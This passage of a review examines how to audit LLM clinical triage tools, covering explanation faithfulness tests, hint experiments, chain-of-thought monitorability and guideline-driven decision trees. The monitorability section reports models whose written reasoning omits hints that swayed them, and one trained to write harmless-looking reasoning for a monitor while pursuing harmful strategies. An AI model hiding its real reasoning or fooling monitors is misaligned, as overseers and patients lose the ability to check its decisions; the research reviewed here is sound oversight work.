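| Maternal substance use | Unchanged | Unused |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Causal |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Changed | Causal |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score is 3/5, or 0.60.

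But the last two concepts are conclusions the model drew, and the printed case contains neither, apart from option A itself, so it's hard to see what the researchers could have removed. If only the three findings count, the score is 1/3. The score could also be wrong about the lithium. Doctors associate lithium in early pregnancy with a tricuspid valve defect, which is option D, so a careful doctor might mention the drug to rule that option out. Removing the lithium from the case wouldn't change her answer, so the score would count it as a reason she hadn't used.

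Bolla and colleagues report a mean score of 0.233 across all models and questions, although the scores they list for individual models average about 0.25. The mean was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for incorrect ones (0.398). They suggest that models often reach the right answer by a shortcut and then justify it in plausible clinical language. Scores were also lower on questions where a model gave the same answer every time, so they warn against treating consistency as a sign of good reasoning.

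When the same model answered the same question ten times, the lists of concepts from any two runs overlapped by only 3% to 14% on average. Some of the variation may be different wording for the same idea. Even so, an explanation stored in the record is one of several that the model might have written for the same patient.

### When there is more evidence than the decision needs

Both studies treat a finding as unused if removing it doesn't change the answer. Like any ablation test, this method fails when either of two findings is enough for the decision on its own. Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so the causal faithfulness score is 0 out of 2 even if the model used both.

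The error is worst in the clearest cases. Doctors usually diagnose acute pancreatitis when a patient has at least two of three things: typical abdominal pain, a blood lipase level at least three times the upper limit of normal, and characteristic changes on a scan. A rule engine that counts these findings and logs them has a perfectly faithful log, but its score depends on the patient:

| Patient | Findings present | After removing any one | Score |
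|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut | Pain, lipase, scan | Two left, still pancreatitis | 0/3 = 0 |
| Borderline | Pain, lipase | One left, no diagnosis | 2/2 = 1 |

An LLM can have more than one internal route to an answer, and some studies have found that when researchers block one, another takes over. Barez and colleagues describe a test in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. It may have remembered the answer as well as working it out.

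This could explain much of what Bolla and colleagues found. They sorted the questions by how often the six models answered them correctly, and scores were lowest on the easy ones. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, averaged 0.035 on the 102 easy questions and 0.382 on the 23 hard ones. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same answer. The more clues there are, the easier the question is and the less it matters if one is removed. A model that cites one decisive finding and four that are only consistent with the answer will score 0.2, close to the reported mean, even if it took all five into account.

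Guessing may explain some of the higher scores. A model that picked randomly from five options would change its answer after 80% of removals and score 0.8, far above the average of any model in the study. MedGemma, one of the medical models, scored 0.90 on the questions where its answers varied most between runs. If models guess more on the questions they get wrong, their wrong answers will seem more faithful.

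Bolla and colleagues also measured how often answers changed when the model ran again on the same question, and when another model reworded the question without removing anything. Comparing these figures with the removal test results gives an idea of how much of the score comes from instability in the model's answers.

| Model | Differed from its usual answer on identical runs | Changed answer after rewording | Changed answer after removing a cited concept |
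|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 16% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17% | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 8% | 14% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 14% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 4% | 10% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 27% | 51% | 28% |

For GLM, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, removing a cited concept changed the answer no more often than rewording did, so their scores are a poor guide to which evidence they used. For the other three, removal changed the answer more often than rewording did, by 9 to 19 percentage points. The comparison is rough because rewording alters the whole question and removal alters only part of it, but those three models seem to have depended on some of the evidence they cited.

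Redundant clues probably don't fully explain the low scores. MedQA has been public for years, and a model that recognizes a question from its training data can answer it whichever clue is missing. Its explanation would then be unfaithful, as Bolla and colleagues suspect. Removing all the cited findings at once would help distinguish these possibilities. The answer should usually change if the findings were redundant, and should often stay the same if the model recognized the question or used an unreported shortcut. Both papers leave such tests to future work.

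The hint experiment doesn't have this weakness. The wrong hints changed most of the answers, so the models must have used the hints, but two of the three models never mentioned them.

### Exam questions and requested explanations

A multiple-choice question, unlike a patient's record, gives the model a short list that includes the right answer, so the model can reach it by elimination even after losing an important clue. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cite evidence that exam scores only weakly predict performance on real clinical cases, and that the ranking of models can reverse between the two. Of the six aspects of clinical reasoning they reviewed, they found faithfulness the least well measured. They identified only one clinical study that tested faithfulness by removing evidence, and it used multiple-choice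 questions.

The choice of models also limits both studies. Afolabi and colleagues tested models from 2025, and several of Bolla's were small even for their time. Newer models' written reasoning may be more or less faithful, and a clinic cannot tell which from either study.

Both studies also asked the models to give their reasons in their replies. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that an ordinary model's explanation, given on request, is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as anything else it writes. Reasoning models also produce a different kind of text, a chain of thought, because developers train them to work through a problem in writing before they reply. Several of the models in the two medical studies can do this, but the researchers tested the explanations in the replies. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring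 chains of thought for misbehavior can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

### Whether leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) drew much of its evidence from experiments with hints. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied that reasoning can omit a hint and still be faithful. A model's computation is spread over many parts that work at the same time, so any written account has to leave something out, and they would call such an account incomplete rather than unfaithful.

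Researchers gave three small models general-knowledge and science questions with hints, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, the reasoning omitted the hint at least 80% of the time, much as in earlier studies. But when they replaced that reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one setting, so the text had affected the answer in those cases.

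They then separated the hint's effect into two parts. Let x be the question and xₕ the question with the hint. Let c be the reasoning the model wrote without the hint and cₕ the reasoning it wrote with it. If pₕ is the probability of the hinted answer, the average effects are:

Direct effect = E[pₕ(xₕ, c) − pₕ(x, c)]

Indirect effect = E[pₕ(x, cₕ) − pₕ(x, c)]

To measure the direct effect, the researchers add the hint to the question but keep the reasoning the model wrote without it. To measure the indirect effect, they leave the hint out of the question and supply the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it. With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed from zero for all the small models on every set of questions, and it was often about as large as the direct effect. Part of the hint's influence therefore came through the written reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention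 the professor.

Repeated sampling sometimes revealed the hint. Over 16 attempts, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata, extra attempts made little difference for any of the three.

These results are good evidence that some of this reasoning affects the model's answer, at least in small models on non-medical questions, but they are less useful to a reviewer. Suppose a referral letter suggests that the man with chest tightness is anxious, and the model writes reasoning that plays down his symptoms without mentioning the letter. The reasoning may well have caused the routine appointment, but the reviewer would still not know about the letter's influence, which she needs to correct. A clinic's log would also normally hold only one explanation per patient, and she couldn't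 rely on it being the one in 16 that mentions the letter.

Another weakness is that the LLM that judged whether the reasoning mentioned a hint had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Zaman and Srivastava's conclusions still held when they repeated some of their tests on cases where none of the hint's words appeared in the reasoning.

In the 2026 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues accept that hint experiments can overstate unfaithfulness, but they regard any notable amount of it as dangerous. They also discuss the view that an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. A model might match a patient to similar cases in its training data and then justify the diagnosis with textbook knowledge, which a doctor could check. Checking the justification would help her judge that diagnosis, but the justification could hide a systematic error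 in how the model matches patients.

The two sides recommend similar practices. Barez and colleagues want researchers to keep using written reasoning but to test it before calling it an explanation, and Zaman and Srivastava want researchers to use several kinds of test rather than the hint test alone. Bolla and colleagues advise treating an explanation as a hypothesis about how the model reasoned. In the chest-pain case, that would mean using the missing time of onset as a lead and rerunning the case with the onset stated more plainly.

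### Solving problems without writing them out

Written reasoning is most likely to be faithful when the model can't solve the problem without it. Some researchers argue that on hard tasks the text is part of the computation, because the model needs to write down intermediate results and use them later. Barez and colleagues take this argument seriously and suggest judging faithfulness task by task.

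Models can solve a growing range of problems without writing anything down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than its researchers had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra used no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models tested before it could only manage problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes.

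Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, link this ability to how well a model predicts text after its initial training, which developers keep trying to improve. They also found that later training can give models more control over what their reasoning contains. Barez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking text while still carrying out harmful strategies. A vendor that trained a clinical model to write explanations doctors like might similarly make those explanations less faithful.

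None of these studies tested triage. But if a model can solve a 40-minute mathematics problem without writing out its reasoning, it may not need written reasoning to sort a short message, which a nurse can often do in a minute or two. A clinic that has tested whether one model's written reasoning is faithful would therefore have to test again whenever the vendor replaces the model.

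## Turning a guideline into a decision tree that an LLM follows

A developer who doesn't want to depend on an LLM's account of its own reasoning can leave less of the reasoning to the LLM. Ordinary software can work through a decision tree, as in the chest-pain case, asking the LLM one question at each node and storing every answer. Because the software uses each answer to pick the next question, the log contains the steps that led to the recommendation.

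LLMs now help to turn clinical guidelines into decision trees. MedDM (2023) turned guideline flowcharts into trees that an LLM could follow, and Text2MDT (2024) extracted trees from medical text. Another method from 2024 had an LLM navigate a guideline written as a tree of yes-or-no questions. *Procedural Guideline Execution Training Improves LLM Performance in Rule-Based Clinical Tasks*, by Boonmee, uses that method as a baseline. In *CPGPrompt*, Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe a single system that builds a tree, follows it and logs each step. They tested it on three guidelines and reported where it failed.

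### From guideline text to nodes

The three guidelines are for primary care doctors and cover managing headache, assessing lower back pain, and deciding when to refer a patient with suspected prostate cancer. For back pain, the researchers gave an LLM the guideline's official flowchart as an image. For the other two, they first selected the passages on diagnosis, risk and referral by hand. They split long passages into segments, had the LLM build a small tree from each, and merged the small trees into one.

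The LLM had to return each node as structured data with fixed fields. Here are two nodes from the headache tree:

| Field | Single-feature node | "At least n of m" node |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Thunderclap headache | Diagnose migraine without aura |
| Action if yes | Send to emergency department | Management of migraine headache |
| Node if no | Next feature | Next feature |
| Criteria | None | Nausea during the attack; light sensitivity during the attack; some attacks interfere with activities |
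| Minimum number of criteria | None | 2 |

In this format, a "yes" always leads to an action and a "no" to another node, so the tree works more like a checklist that starts with the most urgent conditions and ends at the first "yes".

Deng and colleagues then checked each tree against its guideline by hand. The LLM had sometimes miscounted how many criteria a node required, or grouped loosely related assessments in one node. It was also less precise about symptoms' time limits than about the symptoms themselves, for example when a symptom had to last more than a certain number of weeks. The researchers fixed these problems by changing the prompt and regenerating the tree, and corrected some feature names by hand.

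Mistakes like these are hard to find once a tool is in use. If the migraine node required three features instead of two, the tool would miss every migraine patient with exactly two, even if the LLM answered every question correctly and every log looked sound.

### Errors made while building a tree

*Guideline2Graph* (Kilic, Gurbuz and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such mistakes happen when converting a full prostate guideline, in which a decision that starts on one page may continue in a table on another. Existing methods found 78% of the nodes in an agreed reference version but only 16% of the connections between them. The paper's method splits the guideline into sections with named entry and exit points, builds a graph for each, and merges duplicate nodes. With the same underlying model, it found 94% of the nodes and 88% of the connections, but 31% of the connections it drew didn't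 match the reference.

Zhou and Chen (2026) report much better results on three radiology guidelines in *Radiology Guideline-derived Decision Graph for Efficient Clinical Decision Support*. They checked the graphs against the source text and found support for 489 of 490 nodes and 266 of 276 rules. They built the graphs with a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, but their test was also easier because it didn't check for rules that the LLM left out.

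*Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest effort, which used GPT-5.2 to extract 42,353 decision paths from 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines. In a sample drawn from 500 of the guidelines, a review done partly by LLMs found problems in fewer than 0.5% of the paths. The researchers excluded guidelines that consist mainly of flowcharts and diagrams.

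Even a low error rate matters, because a wrong rule affects every patient who reaches it. A specialist could correct ten unsupported rules in three guidelines in an afternoon, but only after someone has found them. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) try to make such errors easier to find when converting UK guidelines by having each stage produce an intermediate result that a person can inspect.

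### One headache case

A hypothetical patient's note reads: "Headaches twice a month since her twenties, building over an hour or two. Feels sick and has to turn off the lights. Still goes to work." The log below uses only three nodes from the tree in the CPGPrompt paper. A thunderclap headache is a sudden, extremely severe headache that can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. Acute angle-closure glaucoma is a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness.

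| Question to the LLM | Answer | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Does the patient have a thunderclap headache? | No | Goes to the next node |
| Does the patient have acute angle-closure glaucoma? | No | Goes to the migraine node |
| Nausea during the attack? | Yes | Counts 1 |
| Light sensitivity during the attack? | Yes | Counts 2 |
| Do some attacks interfere with activities? | No | Count stays at 2 |
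| (none) | (none) | 2 meets the minimum of 2, so recommends migraine management |

The LLM answers each criterion separately, and the software counts the answers. The LLM isn't given the threshold and doesn't choose the action. If the tool had sent this woman to the emergency department, a reviewer could look for the "yes" that stopped the path. But unlike the chest-pain log, this log doesn't include the words in the note that led to each answer, because the LLM is asked only for a yes or no. The reviewer would have to go back to the note and guess which words those were.

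Counting also changes how much a single mistake matters. Suppose the LLM judges each migraine feature correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent. A patient with all three features passes the node 97% of the time, because they still pass if the LLM misses one, while a patient with exactly two passes 83% of the time.

### Results on 323 invented patients

Deng and colleagues tested CPGPrompt with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 323 patient notes written by another LLM. They ran each note five times and scored whether the system correctly decided to refer the patient and whether it chose the right action from the guideline, which they call the pathway. The table follows the paper's results tables, but the abstract gives slightly different headache scores, 0.85 for referral and 0.47 for the pathway. The row for referring everyone was calculated from the paper's case counts.

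| | Headache | Lower back pain | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 128 | 99 | 96 |
| Cases labeled as referrals | 98 | 99 | 91 |
| Referral recall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Referral precision | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Referral F1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Referral F1 from referring everyone | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Possible actions | 24 | 7 | 11 |
| Pathway F1 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

CPGPrompt missed no referrals, which Deng and colleagues call a critical safety feature. But a program that referred everyone would also miss none. It would match CPGPrompt's F1 on back pain, where every case was a referral, and come close on the other two guidelines.

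Only the headache cases include enough non-referrals to test whether the system can tell when a patient doesn't need a referral. The system caught all 98 needed referrals with a precision of 0.82, which implies that it also referred about 21 of the 30 patients who didn't need one. In a clinic, precision would probably be far lower, because most people with headaches don't need a referral. If 50 of 1,000 patients needed one, and the system caught all 50 but wrongly referred 70% of the rest, it would refer 715 people, and only 7% of them would need it.

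The label "referral" also seems to cover more than referrals. Deng and colleagues write that actions for back pain range from simple painkillers to monitoring to further evaluation, yet they count all 99 back-pain cases as referrals. If the label means the patient matched any action in the tree, a patient who needed the emergency department but got routine care would still count as a correct referral. The perfect recall therefore doesn't rule out under-triage.

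The pathway scores better indicate whether patients got the right care. For headache, the average recall per action was 0.53. These scores weight every action equally, and there are about five cases per action (128 cases across 24 actions), so a few mistakes can change the result considerably.

### What the invented notes leave out

The LLM wrote the notes from the tree, so if the tree misstates the guideline, the notes and the correct answers contain the same mistake. A perfect score wouldn't reveal that mistake, and only the manual comparison of the tree with the guideline could.

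The notes were also easier than real ones. The paper's printed prompt for the simplest type of case requires the LLM to state explicitly that the patient was diagnosed with the feature in question and to leave out symptoms that might cause confusion. The resulting note describes a woman with the "most intense pain ever experienced" and then says that she has a thunderclap headache. Answering the thunderclap headache question correctly from this note takes little more than a word search. Three clinicians reviewed ten notes for each guideline and asked for only minor changes in wording, but their review couldn't make the notes as incomplete or untidy as real clinic notes.

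Specialists need a lot of time to judge cases. For *CancerGUIDE* (2025), 13 oncologists spent more than 130 hours working out the guideline paths of 121 patients with lung cancer.

Deng and colleagues claim advantages over black-box approaches, but they didn't give the same notes to GPT-4o without the tree, so their results can't show that the tree made GPT-4o's decisions more accurate or safer. Their claim is based on the design, which lets a reviewer see each question and answer.

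### Where the answers went wrong

CPGPrompt's paths were consistently shorter than the correct ones. Because the first "yes" ends a path, the shorter paths mean that the LLM tended to answer "yes" too early. The researchers see this as cautious, since the most urgent conditions come first and a patient whose path ends early usually gets more urgent care than needed. However, the log then contains nothing about the later conditions, including the one the patient has.

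Few wrong answers are needed to produce this many false alarms. If a patient had to get through 24 nodes, one for each action, and the LLM wrongly said "yes" at 5% of them, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

1 − 0.95²⁴ = 0.71

That is about 21 patients in 30, the same number that CPGPrompt wrongly referred. The paper doesn't give the number of nodes, and real errors are unlikely to be independent. But a long checklist can refer most healthy patients even if the LLM answers 95% of the questions correctly.

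The researchers identified a different failure mode for each guideline. On the headache guideline, the system misread negated findings, often referring patients whose notes contained phrases such as "denies neurological deficits". In one of the paper's examples, a 55-year-old woman at a routine examination reports no weakness, no problems with coordination and no new headaches. The tree has nodes for unexplained neurological signs and for headaches that begin late in life, and a wrong "yes" at either could get her referred. On headache notes like hers, which called for no action, the pathway F1 was 0.06. This score averages over actions, and every action the system wrongly chose for these patients adds a zero to the average, so it doesn't mean that 6% of the answers were right.

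The system had trouble with time windows in the back-pain guideline. One branch covers a first episode that began within the past 12 weeks, and another covers pain from the same period that hasn't improved after one to six weeks. A patient eight weeks into a first episode could fit both, so the LLM has to work out from the note whether the pain has improved. This resembles the error in the chest-pain case, where the LLM failed to connect "this morning" with the last 12 hours.

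The prostate guideline relies more on laboratory results, such as whether prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein measured in the blood, is at least 20 micrograms per liter. Numbers are harder to misread than denials, and the system correctly handled all five cases that had no reason for referral. It had more trouble with borderline values when it also had to account for risk by age.

Deng and colleagues also varied the length of the back-pain notes. The pathway F1 was 0.84 for short notes, 0.76 for medium ones and 0.82 for long ones. They concluded that longer notes add noise, but these figures don't show a clear trend.

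These failure modes are worth investigating, but the paper doesn't report how many errors came from each node or whether rewording any node reduced errors. Both should be easy to find out from the logs.

### How errors compound along a path

*Leveraging Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems with Large Language Models* (2025) tested LLMs on real patients and a much larger tree. OncoDoc2, a decision support system for breast cancer that a Paris hospital used from 2007 to 2009, has a tree with 69 different questions and 2,305 possible paths. Doctors had to answer the questions at meetings where specialists decide on treatment, and the system fell out of use because it was awkward to work with. The researchers instead had LLMs answer the questions from the patients' written summaries, and compared the results with the doctors' answers and the resulting recommendations.

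They used Mistral and OpenChat, two models small enough to run inside the hospital, so that patient data didn't leave it. For each question, they chose whichever model had done better on an earlier set of 200 patients. On 30 new patients, the models answered 75.57% of the questions correctly. But their answers led to exactly the same recommendation as the doctors' answers for only one patient and a comparable one for four, which together make up 16.67% of the patients.

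If every question has the same chance *a* of a correct answer, errors are independent, and a path has *n* questions, then the chance that the whole path is correct is:

P = aⁿ

With *a* = 0.7557, the chance of a correct path is 19% with six questions and 14% with seven, so a little over six questions would produce the observed 16.67%. If only the identical recommendation counts, it would take about 12 questions. The table shows how quickly the chance falls.

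| Accuracy per question | 3 questions | 6 questions | 16 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75.6% | 43% | 19% | 1% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 19% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 44% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 85% |

The earlier set averaged about 16 questions per patient, so the formula predicts that only 1% of paths would be correct. The models did better than that, perhaps because their errors were concentrated in certain patients or questions, and because different paths can lead to similar treatment. The questions did vary in difficulty. Mistral correctly answered whether there was a breast tumor for 97% of patients. It got only three of 61 right on whether the patient had a reason to avoid anthracyclines, a group of chemotherapy drugs, while OpenChat got 60 of those 61 right.

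The researchers found that some errors came from summaries that didn't contain the answer, which the doctors at the meeting presumably knew from elsewhere. No model could have answered those questions correctly, and a tool that can only choose between the listed options can't report that the information is missing. Mistral sometimes gave no answer, and then the path stopped without a recommendation.

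Asking the models to reason step by step made their answers less accurate. On the question about estrogen receptors, which help determine whether hormone treatment will work, Mistral's accuracy fell from 74% to 21%. These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and a current model would probably answer many more questions correctly. But it would need 99.3% accuracy per question to answer 16 questions without an error for 90% of patients.

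One advantage of a long path is that when the recommendation is wrong, a reviewer can compare the model's answers with the doctors' and find the first one that differs. She may have to correct several answers before the path is correct.

### Following the tree without help

An LLM can also read a whole guideline and give its recommendation in one step, which avoids the long series of questions. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models this way on 55 decision trees for 17 kinds of cancer. The trees were published by the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centers. LLMs wrote a patient description for each path through a tree, and the answer options were the tree's possible end points. The researchers kept 7,747 of about 16,000 questions after filtering for quality.

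Without the tree, the best model, GPT-4.1, answered 64% of the questions correctly. Models specialized in medicine did badly, with Meditron-70B at 25%. When the researchers put the relevant tree in the prompt, the best score rose to 78%. Further training on the trees made little difference for most models. A small classifier chose the right tree with 98% accuracy.

In one example, a 16-year-old boy has Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, which had spread to his lungs before treatment cleared the tumors there. The tree leads to "consider whole lung irradiation". Without the tree, GPT-4.1 recommended more chemotherapy and palliative surgery, with a fluent explanation, but it gave the correct answer when it had the tree. However, the question asks whether to consider whole-lung irradiation, which nearly reveals the answer. The paper's other example, on leukemia, also mentions the correct treatment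 in the patient description. If many of the questions are like this, the scores overstate how well the models follow guidelines.

MedGUIDE tested models from 2025 or earlier, but newer models also make mistakes when given a guideline. Chen and colleagues gave 16 models the guideline text and a patient description and asked for each step as well as the final decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right decision in 75% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 63%. To compare a model's steps with the guideline's, they had another LLM score how well each pair of steps matched, then aligned the two sequences in order and averaged the mismatch. GPT-5.4 followed the guideline's steps most closely, with a mismatch of 28% compared with Claude's 32%, although it reached the right decision less often than Claude.

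Claude was the most accurate of the 16 models when they had to ask for the patient's information one question at a time, but it reached the right decision in only 45% of cases. In one case it got the decision right but left out a step, added an unnecessary one, skipped ahead and swapped two others. Software that controls the order of the questions prevents most such errors, although a wrong answer can still send the patient down the wrong branch.

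Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, separated the task of choosing the right part of a guideline from that of reading the case. They gave a small LLM and a set of fixed rules the same structured data on lung cancer patients. The rules chose correctly in 80% of cases and the LLM in 60%.

### Comparing answers with and without the tree

Zhou and Chen tested two models with and without their decision graphs, a comparison that the CPGPrompt study lacks. They collected 347 published radiology cases and removed the diagnoses from the text. The models were GPT-4o and Jev, which scores a fixed list of options without writing any text. The table gives the percentage of cases each method got right.

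| Method | Kidney cysts | Masses near the ovary | Thyroid nodules | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, no guideline | 61.4 | 72.6 | 35.0 | 57.3 |
| Jev with the graph | 93.7 | 92.3 | 85.4 | 90.8 |
| GPT-4o, no guideline | 52.8 | 57.3 | 44.7 | 51.9 |
| GPT-4o with guideline passages | 86.6 | 84.6 | 67.0 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o with the graph | 89.0 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 82.7 |

Much of Jev's gain of 33 percentage points could come from having the guideline's criteria at all, rather than from the tree structure, because without the graph it had only the case and short definitions of the options. The researchers didn't test Jev with passages retrieved from the guideline, so the results for GPT-4o separate the two effects better. Retrieved passages raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 51.9% to 80.1%, and using the graph instead raised it to 82.7%, a difference of nine cases. The graph helped with thyroid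 nodules, where the category depends on several features together, but did worse than the passages on masses near the ovary.

GPT-4o was about as accurate with the graph as with the retrieved passages, and the graph also left a record of each question and answer. GPT-4o was slower with the graph, taking 17 to 35 seconds per case compared with six or seven with the passages. Jev took less than two seconds with the graph.

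The record made some of the errors easy to explain. Jev got 15 of the 103 thyroid cases wrong with the graph. In 11 thyroid cases, it treated "ill-defined margins" or "irregular shape" as "irregular margins", a separate feature that puts the nodule in a higher-risk category. The node's definition didn't distinguish between these terms. A clearer definition might correct most of the errors, but Zhou and Chen don't report trying one.

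## Letting the LLM read the case while fixed rules decide

In CPGPrompt, reading and deciding take turns, because each answer from the LLM determines what the software asks next. Other developers separate the two. The LLM first reads the whole case and fills in a form with answers to set questions, and then ordinary software applies written rules to the form:

form = LLM(note, questions)

decision = rules(form)

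The second step is a rule engine, so a clinic that keeps the completed form and the version of the rules can replay that step exactly, even after the vendor has withdrawn the LLM. In the first step, however, the LLM may fill in the form differently on a second reading or if the note is worded differently, and the rules will act on any mistake in the form.

Lu and colleagues measured how much their lung cancer rules depend on a structured form. When a small LLM filled in the form and software worked out the cancer's stage, the rules chose the same part of the guideline as the patients' doctors in 67% of cases. When the LLM instead wrote a free-text summary and guessed the stage itself, the same rules matched the doctors in 25% of cases.

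### How ALLMTS handles a call

Telephone triage suits this design because nurses already work through scripted questions. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses 314 commercial guidelines for adult callers. Each guideline groups its questions by disposition, from calling an ambulance down to care at home, and a nurse stops at the first "yes".

ALLMTS doesn't speak to the caller. It works from the note that a nurse takes during the call. In one test case, a 59-year-old woman's left arm suddenly went weak half an hour ago. She dropped a pan, and within five minutes the arm was back to normal. The system would process her note as follows:

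1. The LLM extracts her age, her sex and her main reason for calling.
2. Search software finds the 50 guidelines whose titles are closest in meaning to the note, and the LLM picks one.
3. The LLM answers every question in that guideline with yes or no, at every level of urgency.
4. The software finds the first "yes", starting from the most urgent level, and recommends the disposition it belongs to. The correct one here is to go to the emergency department now.

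Some questions link to another guideline. If the first question the LLM answers "yes" to is one of these, the software switches to the linked guideline and the LLM answers that guideline's questions instead.

The record contains the chosen guideline, the search scores, any switches and all the answers. This is an advantage over CPGPrompt, whose log stops at the first "yes". A reviewer who thinks the first "yes" was wrong can change it to "no" and find the next "yes" in the list without running the LLM again. But the record has no field for the words in the note that led to each answer.

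### A question with an exception

Some of the questions combine several conditions. In the paper's example, the caller must be vomiting, and the vomit must contain red blood or black material that looks like coffee grounds. There is an exception for a few red streaks that appeared only once. The software combines the parts with fixed logic:

answer = vomiting AND (red blood OR black material) AND NOT exception

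Here is how four hypothetical notes would come out:

| What the note contains | Vomiting | Blood or black material | Exception | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vomited twice, looked like coffee grounds | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vomited once, a few red streaks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Red streaks every time since last night | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vomiting since last night, color not mentioned | Yes | No | No | No |

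If the second caller turned out to have a serious bleed and the record kept the separate parts, a reviewer could see that the exception had canceled the answer. She could then check whether the note supported the exception.

In the last row, the answer depends on how ALLMTS treats missing information: it counts anything the note doesn't mention as a "no". This makes the recommendation less urgent if the missing detail is a symptom, but more urgent if it is an exception. For example, if a note mentions red streaks but not how often they appeared, the exception doesn't apply and the answer stays "yes".

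### How much the rules add

Janiszewski and colleagues tested ALLMTS on 566 invented notes with 14 possible dispositions, and compared it with three simpler ways of using the same LLM, GPT-5.2. They also ran all four methods ten times on a subset of 50 notes, but scored these runs only on which of five broad urgency levels each method chose.

| Method | Accuracy, 566 notes | Under-triage | Over-triage | Correct in all ten runs, of 50 | Changed between runs, of 50 |
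|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLMTS | 95% | 4% | 2% | 47 | 3 |
| LLM reads the chosen guideline | 90% | 5% | 4% | 43 | 6 |
| LLM with web search | 50% | 11% | 39% | 28 | 13 |
| LLM alone | 47% | 10% | 44% | 28 | 10 |

Letting the LLM read the guideline raised accuracy from 47% to 90%. Answering each question separately, applying the rule and switching between guidelines added another five percentage points, or about 28 notes. As in Zhou and Chen's radiology tests with GPT-4o, the record the rules leave is a stronger argument for using them than the gain in accuracy.

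The LLM scored low when working alone partly because it had to make distinctions that services can reasonably draw differently, such as between calling a doctor now and seeing one within four hours. When it only had to choose among the five broad levels, its accuracy rose to 67%, compared with 96% for ALLMTS.

The rules can't change between runs, so the results for three notes must have varied because the LLM chose a different guideline or answered a question differently. On its own, the LLM got the same 12 of the 50 notes wrong in every run, so a majority vote over several runs wouldn't have corrected those errors.

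Five experienced triage nurses chose the correct disposition 94.4% of the time on the 50-note subset. ALLMTS got 49 of the 50 notes right (98%) in a single run, only about two more than the nurses. The LLM that simply read the guideline got 47 right, about the same as the nurses.

### Notes written to fit the questions

The company that owns the guidelines also wrote the test notes. Its staff designed each note to test a particular question and made sure it had enough detail to settle the disposition. An LLM wrote the first draft, and nurses edited it. Real callers leave things out, and a busy nurse may not write down everything they mention. Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge that testing a system on notes made for its own guidelines is circular.

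They also tested ALLMTS on two sets of cases that other researchers had written for earlier triage studies. It was right on 41% of the 43 cases it could handle from the first set and 58% of the 37 from the second. In more than half of its errors on the first set, no question got a "yes", so it made no recommendation. Most of its errors on the second set were wrong recommendations, which are more dangerous because a nurse who gets no recommendation at least knows that something is missing.

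Clinical experts judged that these cases had too little detail, and that a nurse following the guidelines would have needed to ask another question. The missing detail probably explains part of the drop. But the paper doesn't report how the LLM alone did on the same cases, so it's hard to tell how much of the drop comes from the cases rather than the system.

### When nobody mentions the finding

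When a note doesn't mention an emergency, it makes sense to count the answer as "no", because a guideline includes questions about many emergencies and a short note explicitly rules out only a few. As in CPGPrompt, one false "yes" near the top of the list is enough to cause over-triage.

Under this convention, a log can look clean when the decision is wrong. Suppose the fourth caller's vomit was black because he had a bleeding ulcer, but he didn't mention the color and nobody asked. The record would contain "no" for blood, followed by a correctly applied rule and a less urgent disposition, just like the record of a caller who had said there was no blood. A reviewer who replayed the rules would get the same result, and an ablation test couldn't reveal the problem because the note contains no mention of blood to remove. The chest-pain log also has "no" for node 3, but the words "none found"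 beside it let a reviewer see that the answer is based on the absence of any mention.

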